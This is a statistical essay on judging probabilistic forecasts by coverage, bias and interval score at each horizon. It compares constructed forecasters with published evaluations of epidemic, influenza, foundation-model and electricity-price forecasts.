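| Forecaster | Coverage (1 step / 4 steps / pooled) | Bias (1 step / 4 steps / pooled) | Interval score (1 step / 4 steps / pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
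| A: correct | 80% / 80% / 80% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3.51 / 7.02 / 5.26 |
| B: same width at both horizons | 94.3% / 65.8% / 80.0% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 4.02 / 7.46 / 5.74 |
| C: off-centre in opposite directions | 74.5% / 74.5% / 74.5% | +0.28 / −0.28 / 0 | 3.95 / 7.91 / 5.93 |
| D: better informed | 80% / 80% / 80% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.48 / 4.96 / 3.72 |

B passes a check of pooled coverage, although her intervals are much too wide at one step and much too narrow at four. C passes a check of pooled bias, but the bias at each horizon shows that she centres her intervals in the wrong places. Although their widths are correct, an evaluator who saw only the pooled figures would probably conclude from her coverage of 74.5% that they were too narrow.

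A and D have the same coverage and bias at both horizons and differ only in their scores. D's score is 29% lower than A's because she has more information, so she can issue narrower intervals that still contain 80% of outcomes.

The size of a coverage gap is also a poor guide to how much a fault worsens the score. B's coverage is about 14 percentage points off at each horizon, but her score is 15% worse than A's at one step and only 6% worse at four. C's coverage is off by only 5.5 points, but her score is 13% worse at both horizons.

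The pooled score ranks the four forecasters sensibly, but it hides that C is better than B at one step and worse at four. B ranks higher overall because scores at four steps are about twice as large.

If an evaluator needs a single figure for coverage, it should be one in which errors at different horizons cannot cancel. Opoku and Banahene compute coverage separately within each regime or seasonal phase of a series, then average the absolute deviations from the nominal level. They also report the largest shortfall in any regime. Across horizons, the same average is 14 points for B and zero for A. With real data it will never be zero, because chance deviations cannot cancel either. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 24 independent forecasts per horizon, it would be about 6.5 points on average.

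### How to calculate the figures

All the expected scores come from one function of the normal distribution. Let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The average distance by which a standard normal outcome exceeds a number k, counting zero when it does not, is

L(k) = φ(k) − k × (1 − Φ(k)).

If the outcome has mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the interval runs from m − w to m + w, then

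coverage = Φ((m + w)/s) − Φ((m − w)/s)

and

expected score = 2w + (2/α) × s × [L((w + m)/s) + L((w − m)/s)].

The first term is the width, and the bracket contains the average misses above and below the interval. For an 80% interval, 2/α is 10. The example requires these values:

| k | Share of outcomes above k | L(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 21.7% | 0.1242 |
| 0.95 | 17.1% | 0.0916 |
| 1.28 | 10.0% | 0.0473 |
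| 1.78 | 3.7% | 0.0150 |
| 1.90 | 2.9% | 0.0111 |

For A at one step, the width is 2.56 and the penalties are 10 × (0.0473 + 0.0473) = 0.95, which gives a score of 3.51. At four steps every distance doubles, so the score does too.

B's interval is 3.8 wide at both horizons. At one step, its ends are 1.9 standard deviations from the centre, and her score is 3.8 + 10 × 2 × 0.0111 = 4.02. At four steps, its ends are only 0.95 standard deviations from the centre, so the penalty rises to 10 × 2 × 2 × 0.0916 = 3.66 and her score to 7.46.

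C's one-step interval runs from −0.78 to 1.78, so her score is 2.56 + 10 × (0.1242 + 0.0150) = 3.95. Her bias, by the formula for an off-centre normal forecast, is 2 × Φ(0.5/√2) − 1 = 0.28.

The part of the change that D doesn't know has half the variance of the whole change, so its standard deviation is 0.71 times as large. Her interval is correct for that part, and her scores are 0.71 times A's.

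The same figures can be split into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration, as in the coverage section. Pohle proves a general version of this decomposition for all types of forecast and calls discrimination "resolution". At one step, the uncertainty is 3.51 in every case. A has no resolution and no miscalibration. B loses 0.51 and C loses 0.44 to miscalibration, and D gains 1.03 from resolution. Pohle criticizes coverage tests and PIT histograms for assessing only some form of calibration and ignoring resolution.

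### From patterns to causes

The evaluator has to infer a forecast's fault from the three measures. A convenient order is to find the horizons where the interval score is poor relative to a baseline or a rival, then look at coverage and bias at those horizons. The table lists common patterns and the likely cause of each. Other causes are possible, so the last column suggests a check that could confirm or rule out the likely one.

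| Score | Coverage by horizon | Bias by horizon | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than a rival's at every horizon | Right | Near zero | The forecasts contain less information than the rival's (A against D) | Compare widths and data sources, and test the forecasts against the rival's |
| Worse at both short and long horizons | Too high at short horizons, too low at long ones | Near zero | The spread does not grow enough with lead time (B) | Plot interval width and typical error against the horizon |
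| Worse at every horizon | Too low throughout | Near zero | The forecaster is overconfident, or opposite errors are cancelling | Compute bias separately after rises and after falls |
| Worst at short horizons | Too low at first, then close to right | Clear at first, then fading | The starting point is wrong, for example because recent counts are incomplete | Compare the data available at the origin with the final data |
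| Increasingly worse with lead time | Falling | Growing in one direction | The assumed trend is wrong | Compare forecast growth rates with observed ones |
| Good | Too high throughout | Near zero | The forecasts are informative but too wide | Narrow the intervals using earlier forecasts, then rescore later ones |
| Poor because of a few dates | Nearly right | Small | The forecaster missed a few outcomes by a long way | Plot individual scores by date, on the natural and log scales |

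The rows on the starting point and the trend correspond to the two forecasters compared at the end of the bias section. At one week, both forecasters' 80% intervals cover 75% of outcomes. At four weeks, coverage is 79% for the forecaster with the wrong starting point and 60% for the one with the wrong trend. Coverage and bias therefore support the same diagnosis, which makes it more convincing than either measure would alone.

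The KCDE influenza model is an example for the row on forecasts that are good but too wide, because its 80% intervals contained every outcome. Bracher and colleagues found that SARIMA's intervals contained 88% of outcomes. SARIMA's coverage was closer to 80%, but KCDE had the better score. KCDE's developers would have had reason to try narrower intervals, while SARIMA's would have gained more from improving the centre of the forecasts.

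When widths vary a lot between forecasts, the average width can mislead. Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots of the widths instead, which would show, for example, whether a forecaster issues a few very wide intervals. They also propose checking *marginal calibration* by comparing the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of the outcomes. Their unfocused forecaster has an almost flat PIT histogram but fails this check because her average forecast distribution is too spread out.

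Checking marginal calibration cannot reveal A's weakness, because A's forecasts match the long-run distribution of changes exactly. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, suggests a test for this situation that uses the rival's forecasts. If A's distribution took account of everything D knows, D would be centring her intervals on irrelevant noise, and her expected score at one step would be 5.08, compared with 3.51 for A. But D scores 2.48, so A's forecasts do not make full use of D's information. Running the test in both directions also helps to show whether combining the two forecasts would be better than using either alone.

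A dozen overlapping forecasts per horizon could produce biases of +0.28 and −0.28 by chance, so a pattern is more credible if it appears in several regions and in both halves of the season.

### Calibration as an entry test

Forecasters disagree about what to do when the measures conflict. Some exclude poorly calibrated forecasts and rank the rest by the interval score. Others rank all the forecasts by the interval score, which is a proper score, and use coverage and bias only to help explain the ranking.

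Funk and colleagues recommend calibration as an entry test in their study of Ebola forecasts. They computed PIT values at each horizon and tested whether they were uniform. A p-value of at least 0.1 counted as no evidence of miscalibration, one between 0.01 and 0.1 as some evidence, and one of 0.01 or less as good evidence. After excluding the miscalibrated models, they would use a proper score to choose among the rest or to weight them in a combined forecast. The order matters because, as they note, the ranked probability score (the CRPS for counts) would not necessarily have picked their best-calibrated model.

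Their main argument is that a health official who reads that there is a 10% chance of more than 200 cases needs that probability to be right, above all when planning for a worst case. Meteorologists were familiar with this concern. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) credits Murphy and Wilks with advising in 1998 that forecasts need to be calibrated before one worries about sharpness.

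B's forecasts support this view. Four steps ahead, her score is only 6% worse than A's, but 17% of outcomes are above the upper end of her interval, when 10% should be. A hospital that staffed to that upper end would run short 1.7 times as often as it expected.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the top-ranked forecaster is any good. Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, gives the example of an expert who assigns a probability of ½ to heads on each of 100 coin tosses. Under the standard proper scores, her total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. If it lands heads 100 times, comparing her probabilities with the results would show that they were wrong, but her score would show this only if a rival had given heads a higher probability.

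Cooke also objects that the interval score rewards overconfidence. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The correct 90% interval, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95. An expert who reports the single point 0.5 as a 40% interval gets a better expected score, 0.83. However, these scores are for different levels, and the correct 40% interval, from 0.3 to 0.7, beats the single point with an expected score of 0.70. Cooke acknowledges that the example fails if everyone must report 90% intervals, since the single point's expected score would then be 5. The objection is therefore a good reason to require the same levels from everyone, as forecast hubs do, but a weak reason to add an entry test.

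### The case for ranking by score

Tsyplakov considers a user who takes whatever action is best according to the forecast, and scores the forecast by the resulting benefit or loss. This score is proper because no forecast can lead to better decisions on average than the true distribution. Choosing the forecast with the best average score therefore means choosing the one that gave the user the best results on average. Tsyplakov sees no convincing reason to also reject models with statistical tests, and complains of a bias towards testing in econometrics. In his view, calibration tests are mainly useful for showing how to improve a model.

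He supports this with an artificial series in which each value depends almost entirely on the one before, through a formula so complicated that the series looks like pure noise. The long-run distribution, a standard normal, passes the usual PIT tests, but a forecaster who knows the formula can do far better. If the remaining noise has a variance of 0.1, her 80% intervals have an expected score of 1.11, compared with 3.51 for the long-run distribution.

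The economists Mitchell and Wallis argued that PIT tests are adequate if they check for independence over time as well as uniformity. Tsyplakov replies that these checks are not enough when forecasters use information besides the history of the series itself. Pohle agrees, and A and D are an example. A's one-step PIT values are uniform and independent, but her forecasts are much worse than D's.

An entry test can also exclude the better forecaster. Pohle describes a forecaster who observes the state of the world with some noise but treats the observation as exact. If her observation of the state μ in the simulated weather from the first section has a noise variance of 0.5, her forecasts are overconfident, while the climatological forecaster's are perfectly calibrated.

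| Forecaster | Coverage of 80% intervals | Expected interval score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatological | 80% | 4.96 | 2 |
| Noisy observation of μ | 70% | 4.43 | 1.5 |

With enough data, an entry test would exclude the second forecaster and keep the one who knows nothing about the current state. Using the noisy observation lowers mean squared error whenever its noise variance is below 1. Pohle thinks real forecasters often face this choice, for example when a model with more variables contains more information but is harder to estimate.

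### Entry tests with few forecasts

In practice, an entry test needs more data than a season provides. Funk and colleagues had 24 forecasts at one week ahead and 21 at four weeks. They warn that a high p-value does not guarantee calibration, and that choosing a model also requires other measures of quality.

The random-walk example shows how often such a test would go wrong. Suppose each forecaster makes 24 independent one-step forecasts, and the entry test is Kupiec's test of the 80% intervals at the 5% level. A forecaster passes with two to eight misses, or coverage of 67% to 92%. The table compares the test's results with those from simply comparing average scores.

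| Forecaster | Chance of failing the entry test | Chance of a worse average score than A |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 7% | – |
| B: same width at both horizons | 60% | about 91% |
| C: off-centre | 14% | about 85% |
| D: better informed | 7% | about 2% |

B passes the coverage test in 40% of seasons and C passes in 86%, while D, the best forecaster, fails in 7%. Average scores are wrong less often. A test of bias would work better than the coverage test for C, detecting her error in about two-thirds of seasons, but it would miss B's error entirely.

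Four steps ahead, the overlap between forecasts raises the standard error of coverage over 24 weeks from about 8 percentage points to about 12. Kupiec's test would therefore exclude A and D in roughly a fifth of seasons.

A fixed significance level also makes the standard depend on the amount of data. With 1,000 independent forecasts, a forecaster with 77% coverage fails, while with 24, a forecaster with 67% coverage passes. A team that joined late would therefore face an easier test than one that submitted all year. An evaluator who wants an entry test should define it by the size of the error, for example coverage within 10 points of nominal, and apply it only to forecasters with enough separate dates.

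Even a well-designed entry test for a ranking gives forecasters a reason to be dishonest. Suppose a calibrated forecaster has had eight misses in 20 weeks, and a ninth would exclude her. If she reports her true 80% intervals for the last four weeks, she has a 59% chance of at least one more miss. She can avoid a miss by reporting very wide intervals, which would worsen her score but keep her in the ranking. If forecasters were ranked by score alone, she would have no reason to do this.

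### Comparing first and correcting afterwards

The entry test rests on the principle of sharpness subject to calibration, but Gneiting and colleagues themselves rank competing forecasts by their average CRPS. Allen and colleagues call calibration necessary for trust in interval forecasts, but note that checking it does not directly provide a way to compare forecasters. The advocates of the two views also overlap, since Funk co-wrote the scoringutils paper with Bosse and colleagues, which advises against formal calibration tests in most applied settings.

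Milanesi and colleagues first compare forecasters by the curves described earlier, and then recalibrate the one they select. They treat calibration as a correction that can always be made, not as a condition for entering the comparison.

If the forecaster with the noisy observation of μ widened her intervals by 22%, she would restore 80% coverage and improve her score from 4.43 to 4.30. If she also moved her forecasts a third of the way towards the long-run average, to allow for the noise, her score would be 4.05. Adjustments like these would not improve the climatological forecaster's score of 4.96, because her forecasts contain no information that a correction could recover.

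Correcting only the widths would fix B, provided the evaluator treated each horizon separately, but it would leave C's intervals off-centre. The correction also relies on the fault persisting, and a forecaster who was overconfident during last winter's wave may be more or less so during the next.

The argument for using the interval score is stronger when choosing among forecasters, especially with only a season or two of data. An agency deciding whether to publish a forecast also has reason to consider coverage, because the public will read the stated probabilities literally. The best-scoring forecaster's intervals may still need widening before publication. If their coverage at four weeks is far below nominal even after correction, the agency could reasonably publish only the first two or three weeks.

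## What published evaluations found at each horizon

Few evaluations report a score, coverage and bias together for every horizon. Most average at least one of them over all lead times, which hides some of the faults shown in the constructed examples above. The studies here range from an Ebola epidemic in 2014 to electricity prices in 2026.

### Ebola in Sierra Leone, 2014–15

Funk and colleagues' 2019 evaluation is still unusual in reporting all three kinds of measure at each horizon. The epidemic in the Western Area of Sierra Leone lasted 27 weeks, and the number of forecasts falls from 24 at one week ahead to 22 at three. Their main model simulates how infection passes through a population and lets the transmission rate drift over time. They compared it with simpler models, including an autoregressive model, which predicts each week's count from the one before, and a "no change" model.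 Their main score was the ranked probability score (RPS), the version of the CRPS for counts, rather than the interval score.

| Horizon | Model | Calibration p-value | Bias | Spread | RPS | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Mechanistic | 0.26 | 0.13 | 91 | 31 | 42 |
| 1 week | Autoregressive | 0.10 | −0.17 | 61 | 31 | 43 |
| 1 week | No change | below 0.01 | −0.02 | 41 | 35 | 47 |
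| 2 weeks | Mechanistic | 0.14 | 0.20 | 150 | 50 | 65 |
| 2 weeks | Autoregressive | 0.03 | −0.18 | 77 | 43 | 60 |
| 2 weeks | No change | below 0.01 | −0.04 | 42 | 48 | 61 |
| 3 weeks | Mechanistic | 0.03 | 0.30 | 230 | 81 | 93 |
| 3 weeks | Autoregressive | 0.02 | −0.17 | 90 | 53 | 73 |
| 3 weeks | No change | below 0.01 | −0.06 | 44 | 60 | 71 |

The spread is in cases and is equivalent to a standard deviation if the forecast is normal.

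The mechanistic and autoregressive models tie on the RPS at one week, and the autoregressive model does much better at three. The mechanistic model does better on the calibration test at every horizon, although the p-values at three weeks, 0.03 and 0.02, are practically the same. The choice of measure matters most at two weeks, where requiring a calibration p-value of at least 0.1 would keep the mechanistic model and exclude the autoregressive one, which has the better RPS.

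The "no change" model had by far the least bias of the three, but it was the worst calibrated. Its spread grew only from 41 to 44 cases between one and three weeks, while the error of its median grew from 47 to 71. For a normal forecast with the right spread, the average error of the median should be about 0.8 times the spread, or roughly 35 here. Forecaster B in the random-walk example had the same problem, because its intervals had the same width at every horizon.

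The RPS penalised this fault lightly. At three weeks, the "no change" model had a better RPS (60) than the mechanistic model (81). Funk and colleagues also used the Dawid–Sebastiani score, a proper score that depends only on the forecast's mean and variance and squares the error of the mean. On this score, the mechanistic model (15) did better than the "no change" model (29). Both scores ranked the autoregressive model first at that horizon.

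The same rule of thumb suggests that the mechanistic model's forecasts were too wide. At three weeks their average spread was 230 cases, which would correspond to an average error of about 180, but the actual average error was 93. The calibration test may not have detected this because it weights every week equally, whereas the weeks with the most cases dominate the average spread.

The study gives the mechanistic model an advantage because Funk and colleagues chose the best-calibrated of 16 variants using the same data on which they then compared it with the simpler models. The variant they had published during the epidemic did much worse, with p-values of 0.02 at one and two weeks and below 0.01 after that. They acknowledge that they would have noticed this if they had tracked their forecasts in real time.

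The mechanistic model's bias continued to grow, reaching 0.40 at four weeks and 0.44 at five. This growth is weak evidence by itself. With overlapping forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's average bias would have a standard error of about 0.12 at one week and 0.21 at three, so the model's biases of 0.13 and 0.30 at those horizons could both be chance. Falling transmission would explain the growth, which makes it more believable.

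### COVID-19 deaths in the United States, 2020–21

Cramer and colleagues evaluated death forecasts from 28 models in 55 locations over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. They report the mean WIS at the shortest and longest of the hub's four main horizons.

| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WIS of the baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Lowest mean WIS of any model | 24.9 | 39.9 |
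| Models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |

All models' forecasts got worse with lead time, but those of the "no change" baseline got worse faster than most. The best model's WIS was 30% lower than the baseline's at one week and 43% lower at four weeks. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so case reports help predict deaths a month ahead, and the baseline doesn't use them.

A few teams forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. For the two that covered all 50 states, the average WIS at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the average at one week. Wider distributions and penalties for both overprediction and underprediction contributed to the increase, but the underprediction penalty grew most. The models gave too little probability to a new wave. Scores did not clearly differ between 8 and 20 weeks ahead, so most of the loss of accuracy had occurred by the eighth week.

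Cramer and colleagues report coverage only as an average over the four horizons. Among five of the models, this average has little relation to the score.

| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 0.75 | 41% | 84% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 22% | 52% |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
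| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

GT-DeepCOVID and USC-SI_kJalpha have the same relative WIS, but almost half of the outcomes fell outside USC-SI_kJalpha's 95% intervals. Its medians must have been good to make up for this, and wider intervals would probably have improved its ranking. The epiforecasts-ensemble1 model has nearly the same coverage as the baseline, but its score is three times as bad. A few very large errors would produce that combination.

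The paper's results and discussion sections are hard to reconcile on how lead time affects coverage. According to the results, coverage did not change substantially between one and four weeks for most models, and at longer horizons the coverage of 95% intervals was stable or declined. According to the discussion, calibration was substantially worse at longer horizons.

The four waves that Cramer and colleagues examined separately may be part of the answer. The ensemble forecast too few deaths as each wave rose and too many as it fell, and undercoverage and bias were generally worse at four weeks than at one. Its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota and Florida. The forecasts for Louisiana and Michigan had the same bias, but their intervals contained at least 95% of outcomes because they were very wide. Pooling all 79 weeks would hide most of this, because the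 results would include quiet periods and the opposite errors would offset each other.

Cramer and colleagues chose these waves after the fact, and warn that judging forecasters only at turning points can reward those who regularly predict extreme changes. But this selection would not make an ideal forecaster's predictions too low throughout the rise and too high throughout the fall in wave after wave.

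### COVID-19 cases, 2020–21

Case forecasts did much worse than death forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, published in 2024, analyses 9.7 million case forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. Only seven models beat the baseline for cases in states and territories, compared with 18 for deaths. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical level, and some models' 95% intervals contained as few as 23%. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated periods of low coverage. In the last set it published, the reported number of cases was outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

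The study found that both the WIS and coverage were worse at four weeks than at one, but even one-week forecasts were unreliable when a wave began. In November 2020, fewer than half of the outcomes for states and territories fell inside the ensemble's one-week 95% intervals. One such week is weak evidence of a recurring problem, because the same unexpected change can affect many states at once. But coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew, and three such failures in about a year are harder to attribute to chance.

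The baseline always forecasts a flat line, but it did better than most models while cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wider. A large part of the models' problem was that their intervals were too narrow, though a reader who saw the score without its components might conclude that they had forecast the wrong trend.

LNQ-ens1 was the best model in the study and the only one whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographical level. It has forecasts for about two-thirds of the period, ending in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Relative WIS partly adjusts for this but coverage does not, so LNQ-ens1's coverage is not comparable with that of a model with forecasts through the Delta and Omicron waves.

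A smaller European study is more useful for case figures at separate horizons. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022) evaluated 15 models over twelve weekly forecasts from January to March 2021, the second part of their pre-registered study. The table shows the median ensemble, which they had named in advance as their main combined forecast.

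| Target | Horizon | Mean WIS | WIS ÷ baseline's WIS | Coverage, 50% | Coverage, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 1 week | 4,660 | 0.59 | 67% | 100% |
| Cases, Germany | 2 weeks | 12,734 | 0.73 | 42% | 83% |
| Cases, Poland | 1 week | 4,403 | 0.45 | 58% | 100% |
| Cases, Poland | 2 weeks | 16,241 | 0.72 | 33% | 83% |
| Deaths, Germany | 1 week | 150 | 0.54 | 75% | 100% |
| Deaths, Germany | 2 weeks | 225 | 0.43 | 58% | 100% |
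| Deaths, Poland | 1 week | 103 | 0.62 | 67% | 100% |
| Deaths, Poland | 2 weeks | 137 | 0.50 | 75% | 100% |

For deaths, the ensemble's lead over the baseline grew with the horizon, as it did in the United States. For cases, the lead shrank and coverage fell in both countries. In Germany, the 50% intervals contained eight of twelve outcomes (67%) at one week and five (42%) at two weeks, a drop that could easily be chance. Poland's similar drop adds less evidence than it seems to, because the Alpha variant was driving up case numbers in both countries at the time.

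The results at four weeks are more convincing. Bracher and colleagues pooled the two parts of their study, which gave 19 case forecasts per country. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 13 of the 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 in Poland. If the forecasts were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss six or more of the 19 outcomes in only about 0.02% of such studies. Four-week forecasts overlap, so only two or three surprises may have caused all the misses, but the coverage of the ensemble's death forecasts stayed close to nominal over the same weeks. The ensemble's case forecasts clearly beat the baseline at one week but failed to beat it at three and four weeks.

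That baseline is easy to outperform because its prediction intervals do not widen with lead time. For German cases, the coverage of its 95% intervals fell from 92% at one week to 58% at two weeks.

Model rankings can change with lead time. The Polish model MOCOS-agent1, which simulates individual people, had a worse WIS for Polish cases than the ensemble at one week (4,978 against 4,403) but a 30% better one at two weeks (11,380 against 16,241). Its 95% intervals contained only 67% of outcomes at both horizons. Its advantage came largely from the April peak, which its developers predicted because they expected tighter restrictions at the end of March and a seasonal effect. Most other models forecast continued growth. Twelve weeks with one turning point are too little evidence to tell whether the model is generally better at longer range.

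### Influenza admissions in the United States, 2022–25

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) compares ways of combining the forecasts of about 30 teams over three influenza seasons. The CDC's own ensemble takes the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile. The alternatives take a weighted median or weighted mean, giving more weight to teams that scored well in the previous two, four or six weeks. Each forecast covers the current week and the next three, and the study averages all its results over these four horizons. Relative WIS here compares an ensemble's WIS with that of the CDC's unweighted ensemble.

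| National forecasts | Mean WIS | Relative WIS | Coverage, 50% | Coverage, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, weighted median (4 weeks) | 2,502 | 0.97 | 57.7% | 78.8% |
| 2022–23, weighted mean (4 weeks) | 9,145 | 3.53 | 55.8% | 78.8% |
| 2024–25, weighted mean (2 weeks) | 2,272 | 0.80 | 76.2% | 96.4% |
| 2024–25, unweighted median | 2,828 | 1.00 | 70.2% | 91.7% |
| 2024–25, baseline | 5,025 | 1.78 | 35.7% | 71.4% |

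The two ensembles from 2022–23 had almost identical coverage, but the weighted mean's WIS of 9,145 was nearly four times that of the other. The average error of the weighted mean's median forecast was 5,340 admissions, so that median alone, without intervals, would have scored better. One or two teams probably caused the high WIS by submitting implausibly high upper quantiles, which raise the mean of the teams' forecasts but hardly affect the median.

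The 50% intervals of the best national ensemble of 2024–25 contained 76% of outcomes (64 of 84, with 21 forecasts at each horizon). The baseline's 50% intervals contained 36%, which was closer to nominal, but its WIS was more than twice as high. The ensemble would probably have scored even better with narrower inner intervals, but the pooled coverage doesn't show which horizons needed them. Both columns of invented counts below fit the total of 64.

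| Horizon | Outcomes inside, if the fault is everywhere | Outcomes inside, if the fault is at short range |
|---|---|---|
| Current week | 16 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| 1 week later | 16 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| 2 weeks later | 16 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| 3 weeks later | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 |

In the first case, the forecaster should narrow all the intervals. In the second, the intervals for the last week are already the right width, and narrowing them would make them overconfident.

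Results also differed between places and seasons. The 50% intervals of the same two-week weighted mean contained 59% of outcomes across the states and 76% nationally. It was the best national ensemble in 2024–25, but in 2022–23 its WIS was 2.3 times that of the unweighted median. The study therefore concludes that the unweighted median may be the safer choice until one of the alternatives does well more consistently.

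Influpaint, a model by Lemaitre and Lessler from the same season, had the opposite problem. It ranked first of 36 on the WIS in real time, but its 50% intervals contained 14.8% of outcomes and its 90% intervals contained 52.6%. It ranked only 11th on relative WIS, which suggests that its forecasts were somewhat easier than average. Anyone who chose it for its mean WIS and planned with its 90% intervals would have seen outcomes fall outside them nearly half the time.

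Lemaitre and Lessler's retrospective forecasts for the same season, based on final data, had coverage of 51% and 85% at those levels. Influpaint does not correct for late reporting, so incomplete recent counts may explain part of the difference. If so, coverage should be worst at the shortest horizon, but this can't be checked from the published figures, which pool the horizons.

### General-purpose time-series models in 2026

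Developers now train forecasting models on many unrelated series and apply them to new ones without further fitting. According to *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), conclusions about the calibration of such models can depend on the horizon step and on how the evaluator aggregates the results. TinyCast, a model of this kind with only 146,505 parameters, illustrates this dependence.

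Steinhauser (2026) tested TinyCast on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 combinations of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast horizon. The model's 80% intervals contained 68.0% of outcomes overall.

| Forecast term | Combinations | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 55 | 83.0% |
| Medium | 21 | 67.4% |
| Long | 21 | 60.0% |

The overall figure weights each combination by its number of forecast steps, so long horizons dominate it. With equal weights, the average would be roughly 75%.

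The three terms use different datasets, so the decline might have come from the data rather than the lead time. To check, Steinhauser compared only the 14 datasets that appear at all three terms. The gap between the short and long terms widened from 23.0 to 25.9 points, which makes lead time the better explanation.

The cause is how the model produces long forecasts. It forecasts 48 steps, adds the median forecast for each step to the history as if it had been observed, and then forecasts the next 48. The second block's intervals therefore ignore the uncertainty in the first. A random walk shows how much this can matter. Suppose each block's forecast distribution is correct given its starting value, but each new block starts from the previous block's final median. By the end of the second block, the true variance is twice what the model assumes. The 80% intervals then contain 80% of outcomes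 at the end of the first block, 63% at the end of the second and 54% at the end of the third.

Steinhauser tried feeding back a randomly sampled quantile instead of the median. Long-term coverage rose only from 60.0% to 66.3%, and the intervals became 16% wider. More than two-thirds of the gap to nominal coverage remained, and Steinhauser did not establish whether the rest came from the same mechanism or from intervals that were too narrow to begin with. The interval score improved on 39 of the 44 combinations that needed more than one block.

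TinyCast's scaled interval score gave little sign of a problem. It was 45% lower than that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, and about as good as that of a model with 62 times as many parameters. The benchmark scores 95% intervals, but TinyCast's outermost quantiles are 10% and 90%, so the scoring software had to extrapolate the endpoints of the intervals.

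Few published evaluations report figures by horizon for larger models. *ISOMORPH* (2026) reports them for Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, three widely used general-purpose models, on data from a simulated supply chain. The table shows the coverage of the models' 80% intervals on two of the study's four targets.

| Target | Chronos | TimesFM | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 69.5%, falling to 63.0% at long horizons | 75.6% to 80.1% | 80.1% to 84.2% |
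| Fill rate | 0.5% to 3.0% | 13.4% to 16.5% at 7 to 14 steps, 96.8% at 30 | 93.0% to 96.8% |

On demand, Chronos's coverage fell as TinyCast's did, but from a lower starting point, while the other two models stayed close to 80%. On the fill rate, the share of orders met, TimesFM's intervals went from much too narrow to too wide within a single forecast. The same happened on order backlogs, where its coverage ranged from 30.0% to 91.1%. Averaging over horizons would hide these changes. The data come from one simulated system, so the pattern may not carry over to other series, but it shows that coverage does not always fall smoothly with lead time.

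Evaluations of newer models report better calibration, but mostly as averages. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares its model with others on the WIS and on the average absolute gap between nominal and empirical coverage, using 90%, 95% and 98% intervals. Chronos-2 was best in 23 of 24 combinations of measure and interval. This is a strong result for wide intervals, but a benchmark average would not show a decline like TinyCast's.

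*t₀* (2026) reports that its new model's pooled quantile coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of nominal at all eleven levels. But the model's quantiles were too low on datasets with few forecast steps, and those datasets count for less in the pooled figure. Weighting by the number of steps made TinyCast look worse and *t₀* look better.

### Electricity prices in New South Wales, April 2026

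Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, added 90% intervals to the price forecasts that the Australian market operator publishes for the next hour. They used five methods of conformal prediction, which builds intervals from the errors of past forecasts. The point forecasts were the same for all five, so any difference comes from the intervals. The table shows two of the methods, each with about 2,400 intervals per horizon, which gives a clearer ranking than a smaller sample would.

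| Horizon | Coverage, split | Coverage, PID | Width, split | Width, PID | Interval score, split | Interval score, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90.5% | 89.5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 58.1 | 44.8 |
| 30 minutes | 90.5% | 89.1% | 48.2 | 42.8 | 81.0 | 76.1 |
| 45 minutes | 90.6% | 88.6% | 57.5 | 60.9 | 99.2 | 110.3 |
| 60 minutes | 90.7% | 88.6% | 67.8 | 81.2 | 118.2 | 147.3 |
| All | 90.5% | 89.0% | 53.0 | 52.8 | 89.1 | 94.5 |

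Split conformal prediction sets its intervals from the quantiles of recent errors at the same horizon. The PID method adjusts its intervals after each outcome, depending on whether the interval contained it. In this study, it also shifted the intervals by assuming that the latest known error would repeat.

PID's interval score was 23% better than the other method's at 15 minutes and 25% worse at an hour, although the two methods had nearly the same coverage at every horizon. Their average widths, pooled over horizons, were also close, at 53.0 and 52.8 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

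Splitting the score into interval width and penalties for misses shows why. At 15 minutes, PID's intervals were 12 dollars narrower and its penalties were about the same. At an hour, its intervals were 13 dollars wider and its penalties 16 dollars higher. The change is probably due to PID's assumption that the last error will repeat. At the shortest horizon, that error comes from the price 15 minutes before the one being forecast, and at the longest, from the price an hour before. Wang and Girolimetto point to a related weakness, that PID treats each horizon separately and does not use the relation between errors at different horizons. AcMCP, a method that does use it, had the narrowest intervals at 45 and 60 minutes but not the best scores.

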